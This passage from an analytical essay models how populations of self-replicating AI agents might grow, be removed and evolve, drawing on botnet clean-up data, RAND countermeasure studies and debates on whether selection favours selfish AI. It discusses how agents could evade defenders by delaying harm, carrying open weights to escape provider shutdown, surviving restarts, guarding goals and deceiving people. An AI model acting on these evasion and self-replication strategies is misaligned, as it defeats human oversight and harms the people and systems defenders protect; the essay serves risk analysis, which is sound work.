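Nobody has measured a or k for replicators, and the square root is only a convenient choice, but the general result doesn't require either the measurements or that particular function. If additional harm brings diminishing gains while removal keeps rising in proportion, replicators that do an intermediate amount of harm spread best, and a stronger response from defenders lowers that amount. If the gains didn't diminish, no intermediate amount would be best.

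#### Agents that the model gets wrong

In the model, an agent succeeds by leaving many copies. But an agent told to black out a city for one night needs to survive only until then, and whoever launched it may not care if defenders remove every copy the next morning. Such agents can remain a small share of the population and still do most of the damage.

A population of destructive agents can also persist without growing on its own, as long as people keep launching more. If people launch ten a day and the existing ones decline by 2% a day, the population settles at 500, where daily losses equal daily arrivals. Migration from other categories similarly sustains the destructive 3% in Ånestrand's forecast.

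The model also treats an agent's harm as fixed. A destructive agent could delay its attacks, as the patient helper delayed its advice, and defenders who respond to harm would leave it alone in the meantime. Selective removal therefore favours harmless behaviour more reliably than harmless goals. If nearly every agent in a population behaves well, defenders may have removed the dangerous ones, or the dangerous ones may be waiting.

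Defenders' capacity is limited too, so k should fall as the population grows. A team that can shut down 500 agents a day removes 5% of a population of 10,000 but only 0.5% of 100,000. Harmful agents would therefore face the most pressure early on, and agents that were too harmful to spread at first might spread later.

### What botnet clean-ups suggest about removal rates

The closest measurements come from botnets. Mirai is a program that has taken over home cameras, video recorders and routers since 2016. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a medium-sized European internet provider to measure how quickly its customers got rid of Mirai. In a randomised experiment, the provider quarantined some infected customers, blocking nearly every website and showing them instructions for cleaning their devices. It emailed similar instructions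 to others and told a control group nothing. The table also includes a separate group of business customers, whom the provider didn't notify either.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Nothing (business customers) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

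In the quarantined group, 92% got clean, but so did 74% of the control group, which received no help. Much of the cleanup in the control group probably happened because Mirai usually doesn't survive a restart, so anyone who unplugs an infected camera removes it. The email had no detectable effect.

Averaged over the 14 days, 92% corresponds to a removal rate of about 18% a day and 74% to just under 10%. A population that copied itself at 10% a day would barely hold steady against ordinary restarts, and quarantine would make it shrink. Real botnets can spread much faster than that. If an AI agent kept its files on a disk and started again with the machine, defenders would lose most of the benefit of restarts. Çetin and colleagues warn that the high clean-up rates they found will change once attackers gain more persistent access to devices.

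Companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder, a figure Air and colleagues cite in their replication study. This may be a better guide to how quickly a company would remove an agent from its server. If companies removed agents as soon as they noticed them, the removal rate would be about 7% a day.

Removing an infection also doesn't repair the weakness that let it in. When Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory and put them back online, Mirai reinfected six within an hour. But only 5 of 97 customers were infected again within five months of their first infection. The researchers considered several explanations and found none satisfactory, so it would be rash to assume that reinfection would be as rare with AI agents.

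The bigger limitation is detection. The provider acted only on infections listed in a daily feed from a security organisation, and on a typical day the feed listed about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see by other means. If the feed never listed the rest, quarantining everyone on it would raise the overall clean-up rate from 74% to only about 76%. So even a very effective removal method acts mainly on reported infections, and a replicator that gives nobody a reason to report it would be removed at little more than the background rate.

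### Cutting off a provider or searching every machine

Some botnets depend on a server for orders, and blocking that server makes this search less necessary. eWeek reports that Satori, a later version of Mirai, infected 700,000 devices in less than four days. Security researchers then worked with the two largest internet providers in the affected areas to block traffic to the server that controlled the devices, and the providers began patching customers' routers. The block stopped the devices from receiving orders before most of them had been cleaned.

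A scaffold-only replicator, which copies its files but calls a model that someone else runs, has a similar weakness. If the model's provider closes the accounts it uses, every copy that depends on them stops working at once, wherever its files are. The provider first has to tell those accounts apart from the accounts of paying customers, which is easier when an agent's goal leads it to make unusual requests, such as asking for a plan to attack a water plant. Requests to write a blog post don't stand out, even if an agent is selling the post to pay for its own upkeep.

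An agent with its own weights has no provider to cut it off, so defenders have to find the machines it runs on. Someone launching an agent for sabotage therefore has a reason to choose an open-weight model, even though it needs more hardware. Over time, conspicuously harmful goals would probably become rarer among scaffold-only replicators than among those that carry their weights, while agents that quietly earn money would be common in both groups. Stolen weights would weaken this difference by letting replicators run the best closed models without a provider. This is consistent with the recommendation in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) that governments strengthen the security around model weights.

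### When ordinary removal isn't enough

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the latter, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI can attack fewer systems.

Some measures for shutting down a rogue AI could themselves do great harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Vermeer (2025) of the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States might do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations,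 and buildings would still shield many computers. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Another option is to shut down the internet. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, so a complete physical shutdown is probably infeasible. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic or look up web addresses might be easier, but a capable AI could perhaps manage without them. Vermeer adds that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

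These measures would affect all agents alike, whatever their goals. A pulse that destroyed a data centre would destroy the freelancer, the saboteur and the hospital's records. In the model, this would greatly increase d₀, which changes the size of the population but not which goals do best within it. But governments would consider such measures only against an imminent catastrophe. A population of small-time fraudsters would probably never cause one, so at best the threat of these measures protects people only from agents with the most destructive goals.

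Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though they are still speculative. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to run on whatever computing power it could find. However, restrictions that kept the hunter/killer AI under human control might make it less effective. The other proposal, "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs.

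Digital vermin would themselves be self-replicating programs, assigned the goal of occupying computers. Vermeer says they should ideally have a kill switch but might go without one, since the rogue AI could find it and use it against them. In that case, governments would have deliberately released a population that nobody could switch off, and its goal might become one of the most common on the internet. Governments would have a strong reason to accept this only if the alternative were much worse.

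### States, hosts and owners that protect agents

Some agents would have protectors. A state that had launched cyberwarfare agents could refuse to investigate them, or could run them on its own computers. In Ånestrand's scenario, American AIs help defend US allies and Chinese AIs help China's partners, so an agent that serves one side may face shutdown efforts only from the other.

This kind of protection lets an agent do more harm before the harm slows its spread. Suppose half of the world's defenders ignore an agent because it works for their side. Its k falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the level of harm at which it spreads best rises from 0.25 to 1. State-backed agents could then do four times as much damage as criminal agents and still spread faster. This holds only if the damage happens outside the state that protects them, because a state has little reason to protect an agent that attacks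 its own power grid.

Sheltering an agent is also easier when nobody can prove who launched it. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior national security officials advising the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible was a central need, because it would shape how other countries responded. Demanding that a rival government call off the agents is pointless if that government didn't launch them or can't recall them.

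Some countries in Ånestrand's scenario protect the agents that earn money as well. Many governments make it a crime to pay a rogue AI, but a few welcome the extra labour.

Companies that sell computing power have a motive to ignore rogue agents, since an agent that rents a server is a customer. Ånestrand imagines cloud providers fighting a requirement to check customers' identities because they profit from rogue AIs. In his story, the provider or employee who sells Agent-2's weights doesn't report them because the authorities would probably confiscate them without compensation. If that is right, paying companies to report agents might remove more of them than threatening to punish companies that don't.

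The Mirai study has a milder example of the same problem. Quarantine worked, but Çetin and colleagues expect that it will be hard to expand because internet providers have weak incentives to use it. The provider they worked with never quarantined business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. The business customers stayed infected longest, although the researchers think this was because businesses restart their devices less often.

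Protection by hosts favours agents that pay their bills and cause no complaints, such as a freelancer that rents its servers. A worm on stolen machines has no host with a financial reason to keep it, and a saboteur may pay promptly but is likely to draw police attention to the host.

Owners can protect an agent by keeping its files and launching a new copy after every running copy is gone. Similarly, the criminal botnet Emotet was spreading again within a year after police forces from eight countries took it down in January 2021 by seizing its servers and making arrests.

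Restarts don't help agents that pay an owner grow faster than independent ones, since an owner who spends all the payments on new copies only restores the growth the agents lost by paying. But an owner with a backup can restart the population after defenders have shut down every copy, which independent agents can't do. Repeated, thorough shutdown efforts would therefore favour goals that some person still wants an agent to pursue.

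### People who grow attached to AI personas

Ordinary users have already helped AI personas spread without owning them or making money from it. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, most often in OpenAI's GPT-4o. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase from April.

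Many of these users went on to promote their personas. They posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas for other people. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and found about half worked. Users also kept "spores", files that described one particular persona so that it could return in a later chat or on a different company's model. Some set up online communities, campaigned for AI rights, or published long manifestos partly so that future models would learn from them.

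None of these personas could copy itself to a new machine. People did the copying by hand, so the cases show how users might help a replicator but not how a replicator would behave. Lopez also found the personas by searching for them, so her account can't show how common they are or how quickly they spread.

The clearest case of users protecting an AI model followed OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Many users grieved as if they had lost a friend or partner and campaigned for its return, and OpenAI brought it back within days. If a self-replicating agent had followers like these, some would probably object to its removal, and a few might run copies at home or pay to keep copies running.

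Lopez calls most of these relationships parasitic because the personas reinforce users' false beliefs. One reader of her essay objected that people who post odd texts on behalf of an AI they believe is sentient and suffering are acting out of misguided altruism. He compared the parasite account to describing Christianity as an infectious kind of text without ever mentioning what Christians believe. Another reader replied that the texts that spread best will contain claims of sentience and rights whether or not those claims are true.

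Predicting which agents people will protect requires knowing what people believe about them and why they care. But if people believe an agent is sentient, they will protect it just as much whether or not it is. Agents that offer companionship or a cause should attract this protection, which would help some of the miscellaneous 7% in Ånestrand's forecast.

*Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could sincerely want peace and friendship while the text that produced it spread at its users' expense, so judging the persona by how nice it is would miss the harm.

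The same essay predicts that the harm to people will depend on how the text spreads. If it spreads through long private relationships, its spread depends on users who can keep functioning, so the harm should become milder. If it spreads when users post manifestos that later models learn from, each user has to last only long enough to post. If it passes directly from one AI to another, no user's wellbeing affects its spread. The essay tentatively predicts more very mild cases and continued severe ones, with fewer in between. Three parasitologists who read the essay found it broadly sensible as parasitology, though the author notes that AI systems can plan and that developers can change the environment in which the text spreads.

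The LessWrong reader who told Ånestrand that his timeline underrates persuasion was worried about this sort of following. The timeline does include a few million human activists who support AI rights by early 2027, when polls find that 20% of people think AIs should have legal rights. But Ånestrand doesn't say that this support makes any category of agent grow faster. If followers gave agents money or shelter, those that were good at winning people over should spread faster than the rest, whatever their main goals.

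How long such protection would last depends partly on who controls the model. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably in August 2025, probably because OpenAI had retired the model behind most of it, though the model soon returned. She expects the personas to persist in open-weight models, which no company can retire.

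## How goals change from copy to copy, and whether evolution favours selfish ones

Growth and removal rates determine which existing goals become common, but a copy doesn't always have the same goal as its parent. Suppose the freelancer, which sends its profits to its launcher, makes a copy whose instructions lack the line about sending profits. That copy is a self-funder, and because it keeps everything it earns, it multiplies faster than its parent. Self-funders could eventually make up most of the population, even if no launcher chose their goal.

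Biologists would call this evolution by natural selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies to AI:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they came from.
- Differential fitness: individuals with different traits multiply at different rates.

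The conditions for natural selection don't mention genes or living things, so they can apply to software. Self-replicating agents could easily multiply at different rates, since agents that pay an owner grow more slowly and agents that cause visible harm attract defenders. They also meet the inheritance condition, because a copy with the same weights and instructions resembles its parent more closely than any animal resembles its own. However, they may not meet the variation condition.

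### Where the differences come from

Copying a file introduces almost no errors. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate for living cells of at most about one in ten billion base pairs per generation. At the same rate per bit, a copy of Qwen3.5-122B's 119-gigabyte file would contain about 95 wrong bits out of roughly 950 billion. So few errors are very unlikely to turn one coherent goal into another. An agent could also detect even one wrong bit by comparing checksums (short numbers calculated from a file's contents) and send the file again.

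Fast copying doesn't help a population adapt unless its members vary. Hendrycks cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. A million identical agents therefore can't evolve. Boudry and Friederich say roughly the same is true of most computer viruses, because some spread more than others but their copies don't mutate.

For AI agents, nearly all the useful variation would come from changes that agents, people or companies make, whether or not they mean to change a goal.

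| Source of change | What it can change | Do later copies inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error in the weights | Usually nothing noticeable | Yes, if nobody detects it |
| Rewritten prompt | The assigned goal | Yes |
| Notes from the parent | Skills, and possibly the assigned goal | Yes, until an agent deletes or rewrites them |
| Fine-tuning | Learned goals | Yes, if the copy takes the new weights |
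| Switching to another model | All the learned goals at once | Yes, for as long as the copies use that model |

Differences in behaviour affect evolution only if copies inherit them. Qwen's refusal rate varied along Palisade's chain of copies, for instance, but the variation probably came from the targets and the wording of the prompt, so a copy in a new setting wouldn't keep it.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an agent system for five properties. Can it create new instances by itself? Do its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to them? Can it change what it passes on? Do its surroundings favour some variants over others, such as those that earn income or evade shutdown? And can it reach the outside world, for instance through a browser or a cloud account?

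Palisade's four-machine chain had some of these properties, but each agent forwarded its weights and prompt unchanged, and the copies didn't compete. A scaffold-only replicator that rented its own servers and rewrote its own prompt could have all five. Agents can already rewrite their own prompts. In Continual Harness, a 2026 system described by Rana and Singh, an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run.

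### Selection and goal drift

Selection changes how common existing goals are, while goal drift changes the goal of an agent or its descendants and so can create goals that no agent in the population had before. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general mathematical description of evolution, separates these two effects.

Let z be 1 for an agent that values its own spread and 0 for any other agent. The average of z, written z̄, is then the share of agents that value their own spread. Let w be the number of agents that one agent leaves after a generation, counting itself if it is still running, and let w̄ be the average of w. The change in the share over one generation is

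Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The first term is selection. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if agents that value their own spread leave more descendants than others. The second term is drift, where Δz is the average difference in z between an agent and its descendants.

Suppose 100 agents out of 1,000 value their own spread and leave an average of 1.2 agents each, while the others leave 1.1. Selection alone raises their share of the population from 10% to 10.8%. If 1% of the other agents' descendants also start to value their own spread, perhaps after careless fine-tuning, the share rises to 11.7%. In this example, this drift adds slightly more than selection does.

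The two can do much more together over a longer period. In the earlier money example, agents that paid an owner $5 a day grew by 5% a day and self-funders by 10%. Suppose a population starts with 10,000 owner-paying agents and no self-funders, and one new copy in 1,000 loses the instruction to pay. Self-funders would be half the population after about 138 days. If only one copy in 100,000 lost the instruction, it would take about 230 days. Making copying a hundred times more reliable delays this by only about three months, because self-funders grow faster and soon make up for being rarer at the start.

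### Why an agent might guard its goal

An agent that makes copies to achieve a goal has a reason to care whether the copies share that goal. A copy that keeps its earnings harms the freelancer, because it competes for the same jobs. In Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence, most agents would want to keep their present goals. Gallow's otherwise sceptical analysis supports this part of the thesis.

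A parent agent can keep an assigned goal from changing between copies with very little effort. The goal is a few lines of text, so the parent can compare the copy's instructions with its own before starting the copy. It can check an exact copy of its weights in the same way.

Checking a copy's goals is harder when the agent wants the copy to be better than itself. If it fine-tunes the copy to write better sales pitches, or moves it to a newer model, the weights are supposed to differ, so the agent can't verify the copy by matching checksums. It also can't read the copy's learned goals from the weights. It can test how the copy behaves, but a copy that behaves well in tests might act differently once it runs on its own server.

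An agent could keep its learned goals by refusing all such changes, but it would then fall behind agents that moved to newer, more capable models. Goal guarding is therefore likely to preserve assigned goals much better than learned ones.

Checking each new copy to protect its assigned goals can also fail, because copies inherit the instruction to check. If one copy loses that instruction, its descendants won't check either. Copying then takes them slightly less work, and nothing stops their other instructions from changing.

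### The argument that selection favours selfish agents

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon become rare.

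He applies the same reasoning to the rules that companies give their AIs. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to an AI told never to break it, and more. It may seldom use the extra options, but it does better when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. Companies then copy the more successful AI. This advantage depends partly on good judgement, since an AI that often misjudged its chance of getting caught could do worse than one that never broke the law. Appearing useful can also help an AI spread, even if it isn't useful.

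Most of Hendrycks's story is about AIs that businesses and armies choose to adopt. In an April 2026 PNAS paper on "evolvable AI", the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels deal more directly with AIs that reproduce without permission. In the abstract, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They say selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

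They also give reasons why breeding might turn into an ecosystem. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares imperfect control of AI reproduction to antibiotics. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and controls that stop most AIs from reproducing would likewise leave the ones best at escaping those controls.

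Another problem is that developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which also helps an AI deceive people and escape. Farmers, by contrast, can select cows for milk without making them any better at escaping. The institute adds that an organism can manipulate others without being intelligent, as the rabies virus manipulates mammals.

Self-replicating agents could be selected by breeders and by an ecosystem at once. In a scaffold-only replicator, the company that provides the model decides which learned goals survive into the model's next version, while customers, defenders and rival agents determine which scaffolds multiply. An owner who keeps restarting the best earners is also a breeder. A worm that carries open weights and has no owner would be much closer to pure ecosystem selection.

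### Programs that evolved to cheat

The best evidence for the claim about cheating comes from small programs that researchers allowed to evolve. In Tierra, built by the ecologist Tom Ray, programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. Copying errors introduced mutations. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs spread first because they copied themselves faster. Parasites followed, which needed other programs to reproduce. Hyper-parasites and defences against parasites evolved later, and eventually so did programs that cooperated. Ray hadn't designed the parasites, and the paper calls the diversity of these interactions unexpected.

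In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started with a hand-designed replicator that copied other replicators with a small chance of error. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and spread because they took less time to copy. In response, the replicators became shorter too. They also evolved a way to slow copying down, which reduced the parasites' advantage. In models of this kind, parasites drive the whole population extinct unless compartments or spatial patterns limit their spread.

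*Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* explains why parasites do so well. A molecule can't be copied while it is copying another one. A parasite never copies other molecules, so it can spend more time being copied. When a new type of replicator evolves that escapes the parasite, a new parasite can evolve to exploit it.

Self-replicating agents would be vulnerable to something similar if they pooled their money to grow faster. A copy that spent shared money on reproducing and did no paid work would leave more descendants than the copies that worked. If enough copies did this, the shared wallet would run out of money. Separate wallets would limit the damage, much as compartments do in the replicator models, so agents might do better keeping their money separate even though this slows growth.

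Other digital experiments have less gloomy results. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes programs that start from one or two ancestors and develop mutualism, in which both sides benefit, as well as predation and parasitism. In Avida, the most widely used software for this research, the fastest replicator normally takes over. But researchers can also create environments where programs must be able to use a particular nutrient to succeed, as *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains. Selection then favours that ability, which supports the view that the outcome depends on what the environment rewards.

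These programs don't plan and can't inspect their offspring, and their variation comes from random errors. The experiments are good evidence that cheating can arise without anyone wanting it, but they give little indication of how soon it would arise among agents that can check their copies' instructions and refuse to share money with a cheat.

#### Language-model agents that reproduce

Spore.fun, the project whose agents reproduce when their cryptocurrency tokens do well, meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. But the random changes to each child's settings affect things like how often it posts, so they could make it a better promoter without changing its goal. The developers also set the rule for reproduction, which makes the project a breeder scenario. With only 14 agents, luck could explain nearly everything that happened.

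In Anthropic's experiment with inherited notes, performance clearly improved over five generations, but only in one technical skill. Such gains may not last, as *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most systems that try to improve themselves without help level off quickly. Neither study had agents with different goals compete, so neither could show whether selfish goals would win.

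### Domesticated or feral?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because people decide which dogs reproduce and often kill the aggressive ones. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI meets a minimal definition of natural selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody guides the process.

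AIs are "domesticated" in this sense if humans control their reproduction, but they can still be dangerous. An army could breed AIs to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

They consider whether an AI might pretend to be tame so that developers keep it. They reply that an AI that did this to protect its own selfish aims would already be selfish, so selection couldn't be what made it selfish. For the explanation to be Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it. This answers Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but if training has already produced a selfish AI, its deception would be just as dangerous.

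In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral* with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), whose paper it discussed. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought they had overstated how close it was. They replied that breeders of complex AIs will have to judge them by their behaviour and could miss rare but catastrophic failures. Deception could also give AIs leverage over people and help them gain the ability to reproduce.

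They cited the Fudan and Palisade experiments as evidence that the threat is near, and described Palisade's agents as performing "unauthorized self-copying". But those agents were following the researchers' instructions, so Palisade's experiment doesn't show a loss of control.

In his blog post *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry continues the argument by pointing out that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. He also denies that today's language models really deceive anyone, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools its users. A moth with false eyes on its wings, by contrast, leaves more offspring if it fools a bird.

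That isn't true of a self-replicating scammer, though it may be true of a chatbot. If the scam works, the agent can pay for another copy, and if it fails, the agent may run out of money. Its spread depends on deception as directly as the moth's does, whatever happens in its mind.

Boudry also says that language models want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and would wait forever if nobody asked them anything. A reader replied that agents already pursue goals for about an hour and that this time is growing quickly. The disagreement matters less for replicators than it seems, because an agent instructed to earn money and copy itself needs no inner desire to multiply.

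The two sides agree about unsupervised replication, the case that matters most here. Boudry and Friederich say that AIs would "go feral" if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time, and that this would be highly undesirable. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A rogue population would fit this description of feral AIs, so the argument about domestication concerns how likely such a population is to arise. It doesn't show that selection would be harmless once one existed.

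#### Would selection be strong among feral agents?

Boudry offers computer viruses and worms as some reassurance, since they have been in the wild since the 1980s and haven't taken over the internet. He describes them as constantly mutating, but he and Friederich write in their joint paper that most computer viruses have no source of mutation. If the paper is right, the history of viruses and worms shows that defenders can cope with self-copying software, but it provides little evidence about software that evolves.

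Boudry and Friederich have stronger reasons to expect weak selection. One is that AIs can take useful features from agents they aren't descended from. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and treats it as a way for AI to evolve faster. Boudry and Friederich think it tangles lines of descent so much that natural selection becomes weak.

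Both could be right, because skills and goals would spread differently. Suppose a saboteur discovers a better way to hide from defenders, and the technique spreads to freelancers and helpers. The whole population becomes harder to remove, but the saboteur's goal gains no lasting advantage. The more freely agents share techniques, the less any technique helps one goal spread faster than another.

Another reason is that intelligent agents might use foresight to direct their own evolution, choosing which changes to keep. This would work well within a lineage whose members all protected the same goal. But no agent would control the other lineages, and a careless lineage that grew faster could still take over the population.

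### When almost every goal leads to copying

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI rely so much on instrumental convergence and so little on evolution, which is known to produce selfish creatures. But if instrumental convergence is true, agents with different goals would differ less in how fast they copy themselves. A far-sighted helper would copy itself as fast as a self-funder while copying was profitable. In the Price equation, the covariance between valuing one's own spread and leaving descendants would then be close to zero, so selection wouldn't make agents that value their own spread any more common.

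Selection could still favour foresight, because patient agents would come to outnumber impatient ones with the same goal. If copies inherited this patience, it would become common among helpers, freelancers and saboteurs. The population would get better at acquiring resources, but its mix of final goals would stay much the same.

The need to check copies would give self-funders a small advantage even over patient agents. The helper has to check for and reject any change that would stop its copies helping people. A self-funder that wants as many descendants as possible, of whatever kind, can skip the checks and accept any change that makes them multiply. Suppose a copy costs $100, checking it adds $5, and agents save $10 a day as before. After 60 days, the agents that skip the checks would be about a third more numerous.

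This advantage is much smaller than the twentyfold difference that paying an owner $5 a day makes over the same period. So while the market is growing, selection would probably act more strongly against agents that have to spend money now than against agents with unselfish long-term goals.

### How many generations it would take

Hendrycks stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on how long they take. If agents with some inherited trait leave 1 + s times as many descendants per generation as the others, they grow from 1% of the population to half in ln(99)/ln(1 + s) generations.

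The table shows how long this would take at two copying speeds. The first is one copy every 54 minutes, the average pace of Palisade's four-machine chain. The second is one copy every ten days, the time a copy in the earlier money example took to pay for itself.

| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations needed | At 54 minutes each | At ten days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 17 days | 13 years |
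| 10% | 48 | 2 days | 16 months |
| 50% | 11 | 10 hours | 4 months |

The 54-minute pace is very optimistic, since Palisade gave the agents each target and planted a weakness in it. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, but selection can't work that fast unless the results of each change arrive as quickly. For example, an agent that rewrites its sales pitch in seconds still has to wait for customers to respond before it knows whether the new pitch earns more.

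Boudry suggests that evolution in the wild could produce AIs with their own drives and an instinct for self-preservation after "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". Even at 54 minutes each, a million successive generations would take about a century. Building such drives from nothing may take that long, but whoever launches an agent can tell it to survive and multiply in one line, as the builders of Spore.fun did, and training may accidentally produce a similar goal. Selection would then only have to make an existing goal more common, which could take tens of generations, judging by the table.

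#### What a new model would reset

A better model might arrive before selection had much effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six months after Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 three months after that. At ten days a generation, three to six months is only 9 to 18 generations. In that time, a learned goal with a 10% advantage would grow from 1% of the population to between 2% and 5%. If the agents then switched to a new model, they would lose the goal along with the old weights.

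Much of the scaffold would survive a switch to a new model. The instructions, notes and wallet can all be carried over, so changes in assigned goals could keep building up through several generations of models. For example, the new model could read the note "never pay the launcher" as easily as the old one did.

The reset would be more complete if people launched new agents on the better model and these drove out the old population. Roughly this happens in Ånestrand's scenario when Agent-2 leaks and replaces most of the existing rogue AIs. The old scaffolds would disappear too, and the mix of assigned goals would again reflect what the people launching the agents wanted.

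While models keep improving at this rate, the people who develop and launch slowly replicating agents would probably shape their goals more than natural selection would. But a worm that copied itself every hour could go through more than 2,000 generations in three months. It would still need inherited variation to evolve, and a worm that always passed on the same program wouldn't have any.

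## How to estimate each goal's share

Launches, copying, removal and changes of goal together determine how many agents pursue each goal. For a category i with Nᵢ running agents, one equation combines them:

daily change in Nᵢ = Sᵢ + (bᵢ − dᵢ)Nᵢ + Iᵢ − Oᵢ

Sᵢ is seeding, the number of new agents that arrive from outside each day. bᵢ is the copying rate and dᵢ is the removal rate, so bᵢ − dᵢ is the net growth rate. Each day, Iᵢ agents convert to this category from others, and Oᵢ agents convert from it to others. The category's share is Nᵢ divided by the total population.

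With four categories, the equation needs four launch rates, four copying rates, four removal rates and up to twelve conversion rates, one in each direction between each pair of categories. Ånestrand's forecast for November 2026 consists of four shares and a total. Many combinations of the 24 inputs fit those figures equally well but lead to different populations later.

### Two routes to 70/20/7/3

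If all four categories start with equal numbers in mid-June 2026, nobody launches any more agents, and no agent changes its goal, only differences in net growth can make their shares unequal. To outnumber destructive agents by 70 to 3 after 150 days, money earners would have to grow about 2.1 percentage points a day faster than them (ln(70/3)/150). They would also have to grow about 1.5 points a day faster than the miscellaneous agents and 0.8 points faster than the cyberwarfare agents.

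These gaps are small. In the earlier example, where a copy cost $100, an agent that sent its owner a dollar a day lost a percentage point of daily growth. A cost difference of less than a dollar a day could therefore put money earners that far ahead of cyberwarfare agents.

Small gaps also keep changing the split. If they last another 150 days, they square every ratio between two categories, and the split becomes about 91.5/7.5/0.9/0.2.

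The same 70/20/7/3 split can come almost entirely from launches. Suppose there are no agents at the start and people launch 7 money earners, 2 cyberwarfare agents, 0.7 miscellaneous agents and 3 destructive agents a day. All of them copy themselves at 6% a day. Defenders remove 4% of the destructive agents each day and 2% of the others. After 150 days there are about 100,000 agents, in that same split.

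Money earners have no growth advantage over cyberwarfare agents in this version. There are more of them because people launch more. After another 150 days, cyberwarfare agents would still make up about 21% of the population, compared with 7.5% in the first version. (The population would also have reached almost 40 million. Ånestrand thinks computing power would limit it to a few million, so growth would have to slow well before then.)

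In the scenario, cyberwarfare's share rises to 25% in early 2027. Growth gaps like those in the first version can't produce that. If the population grew from 100,000 to 1 million in 120 days with the same gaps, the 20,000 cyberwarfare agents would become about 77,000. A 25% share would be 250,000, so the other 173,000 would have to be new launches or their descendants. In the story, the United States and China both launch more agents. The rise to 25% is therefore mostly a forecast of what two governments would do, and evidence about how well agents replicate has little bearing on it.

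### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the second version and changes one input in each row. All the inputs are invented. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Change | Money | Cyberwarfare | Miscellaneous | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| States launch 4 agents a day instead of 2 | 58% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| People launch 6 destructive agents a day instead of 3 | 68% | 19% | 7% | 6% |
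| Defenders remove 2% of destructive agents a day instead of 4% | 55% | 16% | 6% | 24% |
| Defenders remove 3% of money earners a day instead of 2% | 41% | 40% | 14% | 6% |
| One money earner in 1,000 turns destructive each day | 65% | 21% | 7% | 6% |

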